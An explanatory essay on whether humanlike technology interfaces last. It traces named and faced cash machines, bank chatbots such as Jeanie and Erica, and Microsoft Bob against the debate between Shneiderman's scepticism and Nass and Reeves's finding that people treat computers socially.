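# Do Humanlike Technology Interfaces Last? The Record from Cash Machines to AI Chatbots

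## What is a humanlike interface, and why do people disagree about its future?

A humanlike interface makes using a machine resemble dealing with a person. The machine may have a name, a face or a recognisable personality, talk aloud, or call itself "I". Companies have sold products with such interfaces since the 1970s, including cash machines, cars, office software, speakers, household robots and, most recently, AI chatbots. Many of the characters vanished within a few years, some are still in use, and a few came back after decades away. Specialists in human-computer interaction have argued about them since at least the early 1990s. Some think making machines humanlike is a mistake that designers keep repeating. Others think people treat machines socially whatever designers do, so the characters that failed were probably badly made.

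People disagree partly because they use one word for two things. *Humanlike design* is a maker's choice to give a product human features. *Anthropomorphism* is the user's tendency to see human traits in a thing, whether or not anyone designed it to invite this, as when a driver pleads with a stalled car. The older literature often calls both "anthropomorphic", but a company controls only the design. If it removes the face from a machine, customers may still treat the machine as human.

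### The layers, and how they come apart

Humanlike design has several layers: a name, a voice, a face or body, first-person speech, a personality, and a lasting relationship, in which the product remembers its user and presents itself as the same companion each day. A *persona* combines some of these layers into a consistent character with a name and a manner.

The cash machine shows that a maker can choose humanlike layers one at a time. According to the banking blogger Chris Skinner (2014), First National Bank of Atlanta, which introduced its machine in 1974, worried that customers used to chatting with a teller would find it cold and difficult. So the bank gave it a name, "Tillie the All Time Teller", and a portrait of a smiling blonde girl. In 1989 Citibank's designers addressed the same worry with the words "How may I help you?", as recorded in the People's Graphic Design Archive's *Citibank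 ATM interactive design*. This first-person speech needs no name or portrait. A bank could also remove the portrait and keep the name, or remove both and keep the "I", and the machine would dispense the same cash.

So it isn't enough to ask whether a humanlike product "failed". Five outcomes cover what can become of a humanlike feature:

- **Removed:** the maker takes the feature out, or ends the product, and puts nothing humanlike in its place.
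- **Reduced:** some layers go and others stay, or the feature becomes an option that most users never see.
- **Moved:** the feature leaves the product it started in and carries on in a different kind of product, or for a narrower group of users.
- **Returned:** after a real absence, the same maker or another one brings the feature back.
- **Kept:** the feature is still there in much the same form, and people still use the product.

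A single feature can go through several of these, so any verdict should specify a date and whether it applies to a product, a feature, or the general idea. Products disappear for many reasons. First National passed to Wachovia and then to Wells Fargo, and a takeover can end a mascot that customers liked. A feature, such as a voice in the dashboard, has faded only when makers of that sort of product have generally given it up. The general idea, that people should deal with machines roughly as they deal with each other, would fade only if companies stopped trying it. A long list of discontinued products is good evidence about products, weaker evidence about features, and weaker still about the idea.

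### Shneiderman's forecast

The best-known sceptic is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. In a review of *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with his operating system, Shneiderman (2014, *Guest Post*) wrote that consumer rejection of such technologies "has been consistent for the past half century". His examples were Tillie, Postal Buddy (a post-office kiosk), "Ken the butler", Microsoft's paperclip Clippy and the animated newsreader Ananova. He added that designers keep producing new versions, "which will also disappear".

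The colleague who hosted the review on his blog was not so sure. He pointed out that United Airlines had been running a character called "Ask Alex" on its website for at least a year and a half, and that Apple had not pulled its voice assistant, Siri, from the iPhone. His objection is fair, because Shneiderman's list contains only failures, so readers can't tell from it how often humanlike products fail or whether they fail more often than other new products. The prediction also has no deadline, so any product still on sale can be counted as one that hasn't disappeared yet.

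Shneiderman's reasons are better than his list, and he set most of them out in a January 1993 column for the magazine *IEEE Software*. He argued that users want an interface they can predict and control. They should know what each action will do, be able to repeat a sequence that worked, recover easily from errors, and alter the interface to suit themselves. *Direct manipulation* gives them this control by letting them act on visible objects, such as icons and menus, with no character in between. A machine that seems to have a mind of its own undermines that control, because users often can't tell what it will do next. He cited usability studies at his own university in which people wanted to feel mastery, and he thought most users would rather accomplish something themselves than watch a clever machine do it. He also worried that blaming computers for errors would excuse their human operators,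 and he collected newspaper headlines that did this, such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry".

Another reason is speed. Interviewed by Shook (1998) for the *Forbes* article *Banks that chat and other irrelevancies*, Shneiderman called speech "pitifully slow compared to a visual display" and offered Bill Gates a bet on its future. His group had also found signs that speaking to a computer interferes with short-term and working memory more than picking from a menu with a mouse does. He told Shook that a chatty bank machine may seem cute at first, but "the second time it's just an annoying distraction". This last complaint describes a *novelty effect*, a rise in interest or use that comes from newness and falls as people get used to the product. Records of use over weeks or months can show a novelty effect that a first-day trial would miss.

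Some of these reasons may hold even if others don't. People take in a screenful of options faster than they can listen to someone reading it out, and better software won't change that. Predictability, however, depends a great deal on how well the software works. Control matters much more to somebody editing a contract than to somebody who wants company for the evening.

### What Mumford meant by the obstacle of animism

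Shneiderman told Shook that designers don't learn because they suffer from the "obstacle of animism". He traced it to the eighteenth century, when craftsmen built human figures that played instruments and drew pictures. The figures fascinated royalty and ended up in museums. The phrase comes from *Technics and Civilization* (1934), by the American historian of technology Lewis Mumford. In the 1993 column, Shneiderman quoted Mumford's view that "the most ineffective kind of machine" is a realistic mechanical imitation of a man or an animal.

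Mumford's own argument is broader and concerns a much earlier period. In the central passage, which Henderson reproduces in *Laying the Groundwork for The Machine*, Mumford wrote that so long as people expected "a tree or a ship to behave like a living creature", they found it next to impossible to isolate the one function they wanted and build a mechanism for it. One of his examples is flight, since nobody got into the air on a machine by copying the movement of birds' wings. He called the solution *dissociation*, which *The Role of Dissociation in Technology Innovation* (2018) explains as seeing an object for what it could do, apart from the meaning a culture attaches to it. Mumford argued that the great burst of invention around the sixteenth century became possible once people had separated the living from the mechanical in their minds.

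Mumford's theory is about how inventors find a mechanism that works, and it fits one of Shneiderman's cases very well. Shneiderman wrote in 1993 that talking factory robots with five-fingered hands did well in Hollywood "but not in Detroit", where manufacturers mostly preferred flexible machinery that looked nothing like a worker. The theory fits Tillie badly because First National had already isolated the function, and the cash dispenser behind the smiling girl did not imitate a teller's arm. Mumford's argument doesn't settle whether customers mind a face on a machine that works.

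Shneiderman comes close to admitting this in his later book *Human-Centered AI*. In the excerpt that the technology site Engadget ran in *Hitting the Books*, he says that humanlike robots have succeeded only as entertainment, crash test dummies and medical mannequins. All three depend on resembling people. A crash test dummy, for example, has to be shaped like a person because its job is to stand in for one. These exceptions suggest a narrower rule than the one he draws, that human form is useful when a product's purpose depends on likeness and a handicap otherwise. Under that rule, a humanlike interface could well suit a product whose purpose is conversation.

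### People are polite to computers

The opposing forecast is based on how users behave. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two communication researchers at Stanford, spent years retesting findings from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. Their book *The Media Equation* (1996) sums up the results as "media equals real life", meaning that people respond to computers and televisions just as they respond to other people. Nass and colleagues called the approach "computers are social actors", a name now used for the finding that people apply social rules to machines.

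Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. When a colleague gives a talk and then asks how it went, most people give a kinder answer than they would give a third party. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney had 30 participants do a task with a text-based computer and then answer questions about how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, others on a paper questionnaire, and the rest on a different but identical computer. The last group was there to check whether people simply rate things higher on a screen than on paper. The people who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than either of the other groups did, and their answers varied less. A second study, with 30 new participants and computers that spoke, gave the same result.

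With thirty people across three conditions, the study had only about ten per group if the groups were equal. But *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (Nass and colleagues, 1993) had already reported related results. Computer-literate people judged a machine's praise of another machine to be friendlier and more valid than a machine's praise of itself, and they treated different voices as distinct agents. Minimal cues were enough to produce these reactions.

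Microsoft drew on Nass and Reeves's work for its software characters, but the politeness experiment doesn't show that a friendly face helps. It compared a plain text computer with an identical one, so it didn't test what a face adds. If plain text already makes people polite, a face might add very little. The experiment also measured how kindly people rated the machine, not whether they finished a task faster or wanted to use the product again next month. Polite ratings are a drawback for a company that wants honest feedback. Shneiderman uses the term "Nass's fallacy" for the inference that because people are willing to respond socially to robots, designers should make robots social. He objects that nobody had checked whether a nonsocial design would have worked better.

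Later experiments also suggest that the equation overstates how much people treat machines like people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had participants deal with an interviewer identified as either a human or a computer. People worked harder to engage and appease the "human", and the researchers concluded that the computer "did not merit equivalent social status". In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz used a structured text conversation to challenge the idea that dealing with a program is like dealing with a person, and reported that people behave differently with the two. The safest reading is probably that people apply some social rules to machines, but less strongly than to other people.

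Nass came to see a danger in making interfaces too humanlike. In a later paper that Shneiderman quotes, Victoria Groom and Nass wrote that "robots fail as teammates". Calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect a teammate's abilities, and, they wrote, "when expectations go unmet, a negative response is unavoidable." This is the *expectation gap*, the difference between the ability a humanlike product suggests and the ability it has. This explanation of the failures is quite different from Shneiderman's. If the gap caused the failures, the same character might work well on a more capable machine.

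### The 1997 debate

By the mid-1990s some designers were building what were then called *social interfaces*, software that interacts with users through characters and conversation. Brenda Laurel had defended the idea on a panel with Shneiderman, in *In Defense of Anthropomorphism* (1992). In 1997 Shneiderman twice debated a different sort of opponent, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. The second debate took place at the CHI 97 conference in Atlanta, whose press release (1997) billed it as direct manipulation against intelligent software agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

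In one of the videos Shneiderman brought, a display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days each had waited for a decision on treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and anyone could see at a glance that many cases ran well over. His team suspected that some odd yellow lines were a bug, but when they clicked on them they found drug busts, with young people from one county all brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge. He said it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything the eye can pick up in a tenth of a second.

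For Maes, a software agent was a program that learns a user's habits, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. An owner could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept as little as $9, and hold firm until near the end of a two-month limit, and the agent would haggle with other people's agents. She argued that users needed this kind of help because the web was too big and disorderly to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and everyone had too much to keep track of. She also said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

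Both made concessions. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": software could adapt freely "below the table", as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, as long as the controls on top stayed predictable. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that they still need a good interface underneath them, and that users must be able to bypass them. In her opening remarks, she also called it a misconception that agents have to be personified. Shneiderman responded by reading out an old passage from her website in which agents "will appear as living entities on the screen". Maes replied that the passage described her group's separate work on synthetic characters for virtual environments. She then agreed "absolutely" that agents in the most successful interfaces so far were "pretty much invisible", with no character on the screen. Each cited Firefly, the recommendation service Maes had co-founded,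 as evidence for their own position. Shneiderman had searched its website for the word "agents" and found it only in the company's former name, Agents, Inc.

So Maes, who advocated agents, did not defend giving them a face. She and Shneiderman had disagreed about delegation, meaning who does the work, and a program can do a great deal of work on its own without a persona. Shneiderman dismissed personas in a couple of sentences, listing chatty automated bank tellers, Postal Buddy and Microsoft Bob as failures. He also included Apple's Knowledge Navigator, although it was a concept video and never a product that customers could reject.

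An audience member made the most far-sighted remark. Citing the recent research at Stanford, the questioner said that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from anthropomorphising it, and asked how anyone could build a speech interface without borrowing from human conversation. Neither speaker really answered. Shneiderman replied that speech would stay in niches, such as disabled users and people whose hands or eyes are busy. Maes mostly agreed, adding that the systems often didn't understand her accent. Their agreement about the face thus assumed that people would keep operating computers by pointing at things.

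### What each forecast predicts

Shneiderman's forecast is the easier one to test. If he is right, most humanlike features should eventually be removed or survive only in niches such as entertainment. Use should start high and drop as the charm wears off, even when the product works properly. Better technology shouldn't change this, because he thinks every generation of designers believes "this time will be different." A feature that comes back after twenty years should fade again. If millions of people kept using a humanlike feature for a decade when they could easily do without it, that would be strong evidence against him.

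The other forecast has to be inferred, because Nass and Reeves's finding is about how people react, not what sells. If people respond socially to anything that uses language, removing a character won't remove the response, and companies will always have some reason to manage it. Failures should result from bad manners or an expectation gap, and plain, competent products should avoid them even if they talk and have names. Features should return once the abilities behind them improve. Evidence against this view would be a character that behaved well, did what it promised, and still lost its users once the novelty wore off.

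The two forecasts are more compatible than the disagreement suggests. People could be polite to a text box and still prefer it without a cartoon character, in which case faces would disappear while names and first-person speech stayed. Of the five terms above, *reduced* describes this outcome, which a simple count of successes and failures would miss.

The hardest cases are the recent ones. Today's chatbots are based on *language models*, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Users operate them by conversation, which removes the assumption Shneiderman and Maes shared. Companies sell these models in two main forms. A *general-purpose assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, is for getting tasks done. Shneiderman's reasons apply fully to it, so its persona should shrink as users come to want speed and control. A *companion app* is mainly for the relationship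 or the conversation itself. Its human likeness is the product, as with the crash test dummy, and even Shneiderman's list of exceptions gives some reason to expect that likeness to last.

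## What happened to the cash machines with names and faces?

Banks began giving cash machines characters in the 1970s, mainly because customers were reluctant to use the machines. Around 1960, the City Bank of New York had equipped several branches with the Bankograph, a machine that accepted cash and cheques and photographed them for a receipt. The bank removed it after six months because so few people used it, according to IBM's *The ATM*.

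Many bankers had doubts too, because they feared losing chances to sell other products if customers stopped talking to tellers, according to *Suction cups, blue Beetles, and other early ATM tales* (Belcher, 2003). Docutel, the Dallas company that patented the cash machine in 1973, had to do extensive market research to prove to them that people cared more about speed and convenience than about personal attention. Docutel had machines to sell, and Belcher gives no figures, so this isn't strong evidence of what customers wanted. Still, it seems odd that several banks painted a face on the machine after its manufacturer had told banks that customers could do without the personal touch.

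A decade later most people with a cash card still didn't use it. In April 1985 the Los Angeles Times article *Banks Renew Effort to Quell Consumers’ Aversion to ATMs* reported that one in three American cardholders used the machines. The industry called this the "33% wall". The figure came from Linda Zimmer, a self-employed researcher whom many bank managers regarded as a guru. Another researcher, Spencer Nilson, thought it was nearer 42%.

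Coldness was only one of the reasons people gave for staying away. Bank managers thought non-users mostly feared looking foolish if they made a mistake, or losing money to robbery or fraud. Many new users forgot their PIN and went back to the teller. One man queuing inside a Californian bank told the paper that he didn't like people looking over his shoulder, a problem that a partition would fix better than a friendly face on the machine. A woman in the same bank found the machines "cold and not friendly", but she also liked standing in line and talking to everybody, and the reporter doubted that even a machine with a personality would win her over.

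### Tillie's fourfold jump

In 1974, First National Bank of Atlanta put pictures of a character called "Tillie the All-Time Teller", a blonde in a polka-dot dress, on its first five cash machines. It dressed actresses as Tillie for television advertisements and stationed more women at the machines to show customers how to use them. Del Tonguette, a veteran of the business, told Gibson (2002) for *Back to the future* that the bank chose red for the machines because it thought red "was a nice warm color". Susan Bennett, who sang Tillie's jingle and decades later became the first voice of Siri, recalls in The Hustle's *A Q+A with Susan Bennett, the original voice of Siri* that the bank had put in machines and "nobody would use them" because people distrusted computers.

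Zimmer told the Los Angeles Times that each machine handled about 2,000 transactions a month before it got its name, and that the figure quickly jumped to 8,000 after Tillie's debut.

These numbers are uncertain. The bank had none readily available when asked, so they rest on Zimmer's word, given eleven years after the event. The "before" figure comes from the first months of a new service, when use would probably have grown anyway as customers heard about it. Zimmer also didn't say how long use stayed at 8,000, so novelty could explain some of the increase.

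The larger difficulty is that the bank introduced a face, a song, a television campaign and a helpful woman standing beside the machine all at once, and any of these might have had most of the effect. A bank could have provided the helper without the face. Barclays had a popular comedian, Reg Varney, introduce its first machine in London, according to the Computer History Museum's *Mainframes in Daily Life*. Zimmer's figures can't separate the effect of having a person introduce the machine from the effect of presenting the machine itself as a person, as the bank did with Tillie.

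The 1985 figures are a rough check on how widely Tillie appealed. They come from the banks themselves, and unlike Zimmer's figures, they measure how many cardholders used the machines at all.

| Bank | Cardholders using the machines, 1985 | How the bank promoted them |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 60% | Plain brand name, two machines at every location |
| First National Bank of Atlanta | No more than 50% | Tillie |
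| Bank of America | About 42% | Sweepstakes with a $10,000 grand prize |
| Independence Bank | About 40% (of all customers) | Cash giveaway, $2 to staff for each new cardholder |
| Valley Federal | 30% | Sweepstakes with a cruise as top prize |

Atlanta did better than the national average by either researcher's estimate, which fits the idea that Tillie helped. Still, J.D. McBrayer, the vice president in charge of the machines, complained that the bank couldn't get more than half of its 200,000 cardholders to use them. The bank was finishing a large study of the cardholders who didn't, though they had presumably seen Tillie's face and heard the song over the previous eleven years.

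Wells Fargo did better still without a character. It called its machines "Self Serv Teller", then "Silver Service", then "Express Stop", according to the bank's *Dispensing money like magic*. Its staff credited the high usage partly to installing machines in pairs, so that one would probably be working if the other broke down. The comparison is imperfect because Californians used cash machines more than other Americans did, and Wells Fargo also sent a demonstration van round its branches. But a bank clearly didn't need to give its machines a face to get people to use them, and having a working machine may have mattered more.

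### Other banks copy Tillie

Rival banks thought the Atlanta campaign was a success and imitated it. Tonguette told Gibson that pretty soon every bank was naming its machines. Tonguette had invented one of the stranger characters, "Ocey", for the Ohio Citizens Trust Company. Ocey was an armoured prehistoric guard in blue and white, and a branch manager dressed as the character spent about three months driving around in a matching Volkswagen Beetle. The bank put Ocey on every machine, card and application form. In Minnesota, a sign beside one machine read "Ask Mary Cash About Instant Cash". From 1976, First National Bank of Birmingham, Alabama, had "William Teller", a cartoon with the features of the actor Charles Kimbrough, according to Bhamwiki's *William Teller*. Cincinnati's "Jeanie", a direct response to Tillie, appeared on red machines with a painted face.

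So competition between banks helped spread the characters, whatever part it later played in removing them. Ocey, an armoured prehistoric creature, doesn't resemble a bank clerk, which complicates the usual explanation that customers wanted a substitute for the human teller. If Ocey worked, it may have been just as a mascot that got people's attention.

### When and why did the faces go?

It is hard to say when Tillie disappeared. The last firm evidence of her use is the April 1985 interview, in which McBrayer said his bank wanted to make Tillie more popular. First National's parent company merged with Wachovia that December, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *First National Bank of Atlanta*. Yet in March 2003 Belcher wrote that First National Bank of Atlanta and Cincinnati's Fifth Third Bank "still use the characters" Tillie and Jeanie.

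Belcher's sentence is probably wrong about Tillie, or at least very loose. By then the Atlanta bank had been part of Wachovia for more than seventeen years, and First Union had bought Wachovia and taken its name in September 2001, as ATM Marketplace reported. The sentence is doubtful for Jeanie too, because Tonguette had told Gibson a year earlier that the Jeanie machines "used to have a face painted on them". Perhaps Belcher meant only that the names were still around. In 2017 the Atlanta columnist Kempner wrote about Tillie in *50 years later, ATMs try not to show their age* as a memory for long-time residents, some of whom could still sing the jingle. Tillie most likely disappeared some time between the Atlanta bank's merger with Wachovia and the early 2000s.

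A change of owner may explain when one bank's character disappeared, but not why the faces disappeared everywhere. After the merger, a bank from North Carolina had little reason to keep an Atlanta mascot whose song included the words "I work for First National Bank". But William Teller stayed on the machines after 1982, when the Birmingham bank became part of the consolidated AmSouth Bank. And Jeanie's face disappeared without a takeover, since Fifth Third was still running the Jeanie network in 2003 and planning to expand it.

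Shared networks, which let a customer of one bank take money from another bank's machine, may also help explain why the characters disappeared. First National joined a network of twelve Georgia banks in October 1984, and McBrayer gave the network as a big reason for promoting Tillie harder. Over the longer run, though, sharing probably weakened characters that belonged to one bank, because a picture of Tillie didn't show other banks' customers whether the machine would accept their cards. By 2002, Tonguette complained, most machines carried the logos of six to nine networks, and people had to check their cards to see which machine would take them.

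The number of networks then began to fall too. American Banker described a "shrinking industry" in 2003, when the processing company Fiserv was merging four network brands into two. A shared network could still have a character, as Jeanie did after four Cincinnati institutions launched it together. But a network most needed a name that people could recognise on a card, and Jeanie's name outlasted its face.

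Customers' growing familiarity with the machines explains more. Wells Fargo's historians write that banks used names and personalities so that customers wouldn't feel intimidated. Once people were used to cash machines, they no longer needed the reassurance. The machines had also become more reliable, and by 1985 they worked about 98% of the time, according to the industry's trade association. Familiarity can explain why Jeanie's face disappeared, which the merger theory can't, and why there was no rush to replace Tillie with a new character. The evidence is circumstantial, however. Tonguette mentioned that Jeanie's face had gone but not why, and a bank repainting its machines may not have been thinking about humanlike design at all.

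If familiarity is the right explanation, characters should come back when machines start doing something new. That is more or less what happened next.

### Granny, George, Timmy and Maddy

In the late 1990s NCR, one of the largest makers of cash machines, tried animated characters on the screen. By 2003 it justified them by saying that machines were taking on complicated new jobs, such as cashing cheques, and customers were getting confused. Mark Grossi, the company's chief technology officer, said that even with guide lights people tried "to stick things in the wrong holes". In ATM Marketplace's *Human touch at the ATM* (2003), he described how his team in Dundee, Scotland, went through four characters in about six years.

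Granny, introduced in 1997, was a line drawing who popped up during a transaction and commented on it. A customer who took out a small sum might read or hear, "Are you sure that's enough? Uncle Bob's birthday is coming up". Grossi said the team had picked a grandmother because she conveyed trust and knowledge, although the intended audience was young. A later character, George the Dog, was an English sheepdog in a bowler hat who played with toy blocks that stood for mortgages and savings certificates.

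For the third character, NCR hired the D.A. Group, a British firm that had helped create the newsreader Ananova. The result was Timmy, a young woman with a nearly human voice, who appeared as a "concierge" on a kiosk at a banking conference in California in 2001. Most people who saw her, especially the women, found her too flirtatious, and the way she flicked her hair bothered both men and women. So NCR and the D.A. Group made Maddy, who was slightly older and had more conservative hair, clothes and mannerisms. In June 2003 Maddy was on a machine in the Dundee laboratory, and NCR hoped to test public opinion of her later that year.

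Accounts of Granny differ. Grossi presented her as the team's first experiment with the idea and didn't mention any bank using her. ATM Marketplace's *How 'human' do folks want their ATMs?* (2003), which retells a Columbia News Service report, describes a prototype that the Australian banks Westpac and National Australia Bank had used about five years earlier. In this version, Granny scolded customers for withdrawing too much or too little. Her Australian accent was so thick that even Australians found it offensive, according to Rob Evans, another NCR executive, and the banks' customers reacted with hostility.

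The two stories may well be connected, since a concept from 1997 could have gone to Australia for a trial in 1998. But the second story doesn't say how many machines or customers were involved or how long the trial lasted. Some Australians probably disliked Granny, but the story has too little detail to estimate how many.

The reported complaints were about the characters' manners: the scolding, the accent and the flirting. This fits the view, drawn from Nass and Reeves's work, that characters fail when they behave badly and that a better-behaved one could succeed. NCR clearly believed this, because it answered each complaint with a new character. The cash machine record doesn't include a proper test of a well-behaved character, however. Timmy's audience was also unusual, as the kiosk stood in an invitation-only room for NCR's clients and potential clients rather than for ordinary bank customers.

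One detail of Maddy's design supports Shneiderman's view. She introduced the machine and walked people through each transaction, but experienced users could interrupt her at any time. NCR's designers evidently expected regular customers to want to skip her guidance, much as Shneiderman had predicted when he told Shook that a chatty machine becomes annoying the second time. People repeat the same few actions on a cash machine for years, so they soon stop needing a guide, even one that was useful at first.

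### Citibank keeps the words

Citibank kept using first-person text on its screens, but without a character. Its 1989 screens, designed by Sylvia Harris and the firm Two Twelve Associates, included the line "How may I help you?" In April 2003, customers waiting for a transaction could read "I'm working on it, just a moment, please". Mark Rodgers, a spokesman, told the news service that the bank tried to make its text sound "a little more conversational".

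The 2003 wording differs from the 1989 wording, and the approach may not have been used continuously, but it was in use fourteen years after the first screens. It may have lasted because the sentence appears while the customer has to wait anyway, so it adds no delay. It also means the same to another bank's customers as to Citibank's own, and it has no accent or hairstyle that people could object to. In the terms used earlier, this feature, the least conspicuous of the humanlike ones, was *kept* at least until 2003.

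None of this proves that customers liked it, since the only testimony comes from the bank's spokesman and admirers of the design. In the same article, John Carroll of Virginia Tech warned that customers might see a polite machine as "faking an intelligence that's not really there". In his own experiment, people had grown angry at software that offered them advice. A short line of text does little to suggest intelligence, which may be why it caused less trouble than Granny did.

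### Jeanie comes back as a chatbot

The Jeanie name did very well without the character's face. In March 2003, Jeanie cardholders made 14.4 million cash machine transactions, and the network ranked seventh in the country. Sources disagree about when it began. The Nilson Report's *Newline by Fifth Third Supports Fintechs* (2024) dates the network to 1977 and calls it the first that banks shared for both cash machines and shop payments. IBM has a 1977 photograph of four bank presidents in front of a Jeanie machine, but its caption puts the launch in 1972.

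Fifth Third later sold the network, which now belongs to the payments company Worldpay, but in May 2020 the bank gave the name Jeanie to a chatbot in its mobile app. Customers who ask the chatbot about its name get a short history that begins with the cash machines of 1977 and ends with the claim that Jeanie is "older, wiser, and still there to help". It also has a prepared reply for customers who say they love it. The name has therefore moved to a more humanlike product, with a conversational manner and a life story that the red machines of 2002 lacked.

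The first version of Fifth Third's chatbot could recognise only about a quarter of customers' requests, and the bank was reviewing some 225,000 conversations a month to find out why. Fifth Third later announced that it had rebuilt the software and raised the share to 90%. The new version also passes customers to a human after failing twice to understand a request. Fifth Third kept the chatbot's character and addressed the gap between what customers expected and what it could do by improving its abilities.

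### Erica

Erica, the assistant that Bank of America added to its mobile app in 2018, is the largest of the bank personas. It had 19.7 million active users in the third quarter of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Sees ‘Steady’ Consumer Credit as Charge-Offs Decline*. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Consumers Boost Spending 8% as Digital Banking Deepens* (2026) reports 20.4 million a year later and 24.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, so growth sped up in Erica's eighth year. Shneiderman predicted that use would fall as the charm wore off, but these figures show no such decline.

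The bank's other numbers suggest that charm has little to do with it. Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025, or fewer than three per user each month. The bank's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports that customers had spent 18.7 million hours on three billion interactions by August 2025, an average of about 22 seconds each. People seem to check a balance or read an alert and then leave.

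According to the same announcement, customers had interacted with more than 1.7 billion "proactive" messages from Erica, such as warnings about which way a balance was heading. If the three billion interactions include these, the bank started more than half of them. Erica had also reached nearly 50 million people since its launch, well over twice the number active in any one quarter of 2025, so many people have tried it but don't use it regularly.

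In 2025 Erica's answers came from a library of just over 700 responses, which leaves little room for personality or for the sort of remark that sank Granny. Bank of America has since extended the name to tools that customers don't see. "Erica for Employees" handles staff questions, and more than 18,000 service representatives use "EricaAssist", which summarises why a client is calling and suggests what to do next (Bacudo, 2026, *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*). In these tools the name is a brand, much as Jeanie's was once the face had gone.

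It is hard to tell whether the name attracts anyone, because every user of the app gets the name and the service together. Bank of America offers its corporate clients a version without the woman's name, called "CashPro Chat". Erica's software handles more than 40% of the interactions there, and 65% of those clients use the chat. The comparison is loose, because companies have different needs from people checking a balance, but it gives no sign that customers need a human name to use the service.

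## Was it the character or its behaviour that sank Microsoft Bob and Clippy?

Few people encountered Granny or Timmy, and those who did saw them only briefly. Microsoft's characters are a better test of whether a character succeeds or fails because of its manners. Microsoft hired Nass and Reeves to help design them, office workers had one of them on their screens all day, and several of the people involved have since explained what they think went wrong.

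### A house full of guides

Microsoft announced Bob in January 1995 and put it on sale that March, mainly for people new to home computers. It ran on top of Windows and hid the usual icons and menus behind a cartoon room with a fireplace. Users clicked the calendar to see appointments or the chequebook to pay bills. An animated guide in the corner gave instructions in speech balloons. The default guide was a dog called Rover, and the alternatives included a gargoyle, a sullen rat and William Shakespeare.

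Each guide had its own way of talking. In Winograd's examples in *Profile 7. Microsoft Bob*, a rabbit called Hopper tentatively suggests saving a file before closing the program, while a parrot called Ruby squawks, "Hey! You forgot to save that."

Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010) traces the idea to Karen Fries and Barry Linnett, who had designed Microsoft Publisher, which led people through complicated jobs step by step. When they showed beginners an animated duck as an on-screen helper, one man grabbed Fries's arm and told her to save the money on manuals and just give him the duck. Fries had also watched people in a focus group try and fail to write a letter on a computer, then blame themselves.

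In a December 1992 talk, Nass and Reeves advised making the product "social and natural", because people are already good at dealing with each other. They then became consultants on Bob. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Personality in Your PC*, the team tested the guides against some 200 social rules Nass and Reeves had identified, such as not turning your back on the person you're talking to. On the theory that people like those who resemble them, the team also profiled the personalities of about 100 testers and developed characters to match. Everyone on the Microsoft team hated the submissive Hopper, but a group of older men who felt insecure about computers liked her very much. Many Microsoft employees, including Bill Gates, preferred Ruby, who was "aggressive and unfriendly".

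The team changed its characters in response to user testing. Focus groups hated one character, and Nass and Reeves pointed out that it had its back to the user, which was rude. Results improved after the designers turned it round. They also made Rover the dog bark less after a tester took the barking to mean she had made a mistake.

If characters fail because of bad manners, Bob should have had an advantage, since its designers had worked harder on manners than any bank had.

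### Why did Bob sell so badly?

Microsoft expected Bob to sell as well as its most popular home programs, but it flopped. The retail research firm PC Data counted only about 58,000 copies sold, and Microsoft ended the product in early 1996. By comparison, PC Data counted about 2.75 million copies of Windows 95 sold in its first month. The figure for Bob may understate how many people had it, since several computer makers had announced plans to include it with their home machines.

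Gates blamed the hardware. Bob cost $99 and needed eight megabytes of memory, twice what a typical home computer had. This was a serious problem because Bob was aimed at beginners, who had little reason to own an unusually powerful machine. The hardware requirements and price could explain low sales, but not why so many reviewers disliked Bob once they had it running. Technologizer also pointed out that by 2010 even ordinary small laptops could have run the talking 3D parrot Gates had demonstrated in 1995, but none did.

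Windows 95 probably shortened Bob's time on the market. It came out five months after Bob and was easier to use than the version of Windows that Bob covered up, so beginners had less need for a simplified layer. But most of the damage came earlier. Microsoft had sent copies to journalists in December 1994 and let them publish in January, nearly three months before anyone could buy the program, and most of the reviews were bad.

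Many of the complaints had nothing to do with the characters. Magid (1995), in *Review of Microsoft Bob from 1995*, thought Bob was friendlier than other programs but not necessarily easier to use. He had to hold down a function key to find out what the objects in the room did. Bob filled the whole screen and allowed only one task at a time, so users lost a main advantage of Windows. Stephen Manes of the *New York Times* noticed that Bob swapped the usual positions of the "OK" and "Cancel" buttons.

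The guides didn't make up for them. When Magid clicked on a guide for help, it told him to click on a program to start it. He thought the characters might help beginners feel less nervous, but he suspected that once people knew the basics, Bob would leave them "cold and a bit bored". He was predicting a novelty effect after a few weeks with an unfinished copy, and Bob didn't last long enough for anyone to test the prediction properly.

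Tandy Trower, who had founded Microsoft's interface design team, reviewed Bob before its release at Gates's request and warned him about it. Trower (2010) recalls in *Bob and Beyond* that many users found the program demeaning, and that even people who found it useful wouldn't have wanted to admit needing it. This is an objection to the character itself, because a cartoon character that obeyed all 200 social rules could still embarrass an adult seen using it. Trower adds that many users liked Bob, though they were a minority.

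Nass thought the idea had come out too early. He said in 1999 that the first versions of radically new things "are usually atrocious" but often have something good in them. Microsoft seems to have agreed, because it had already built Bob's code into its most important business program.

### The three parts of Clippy

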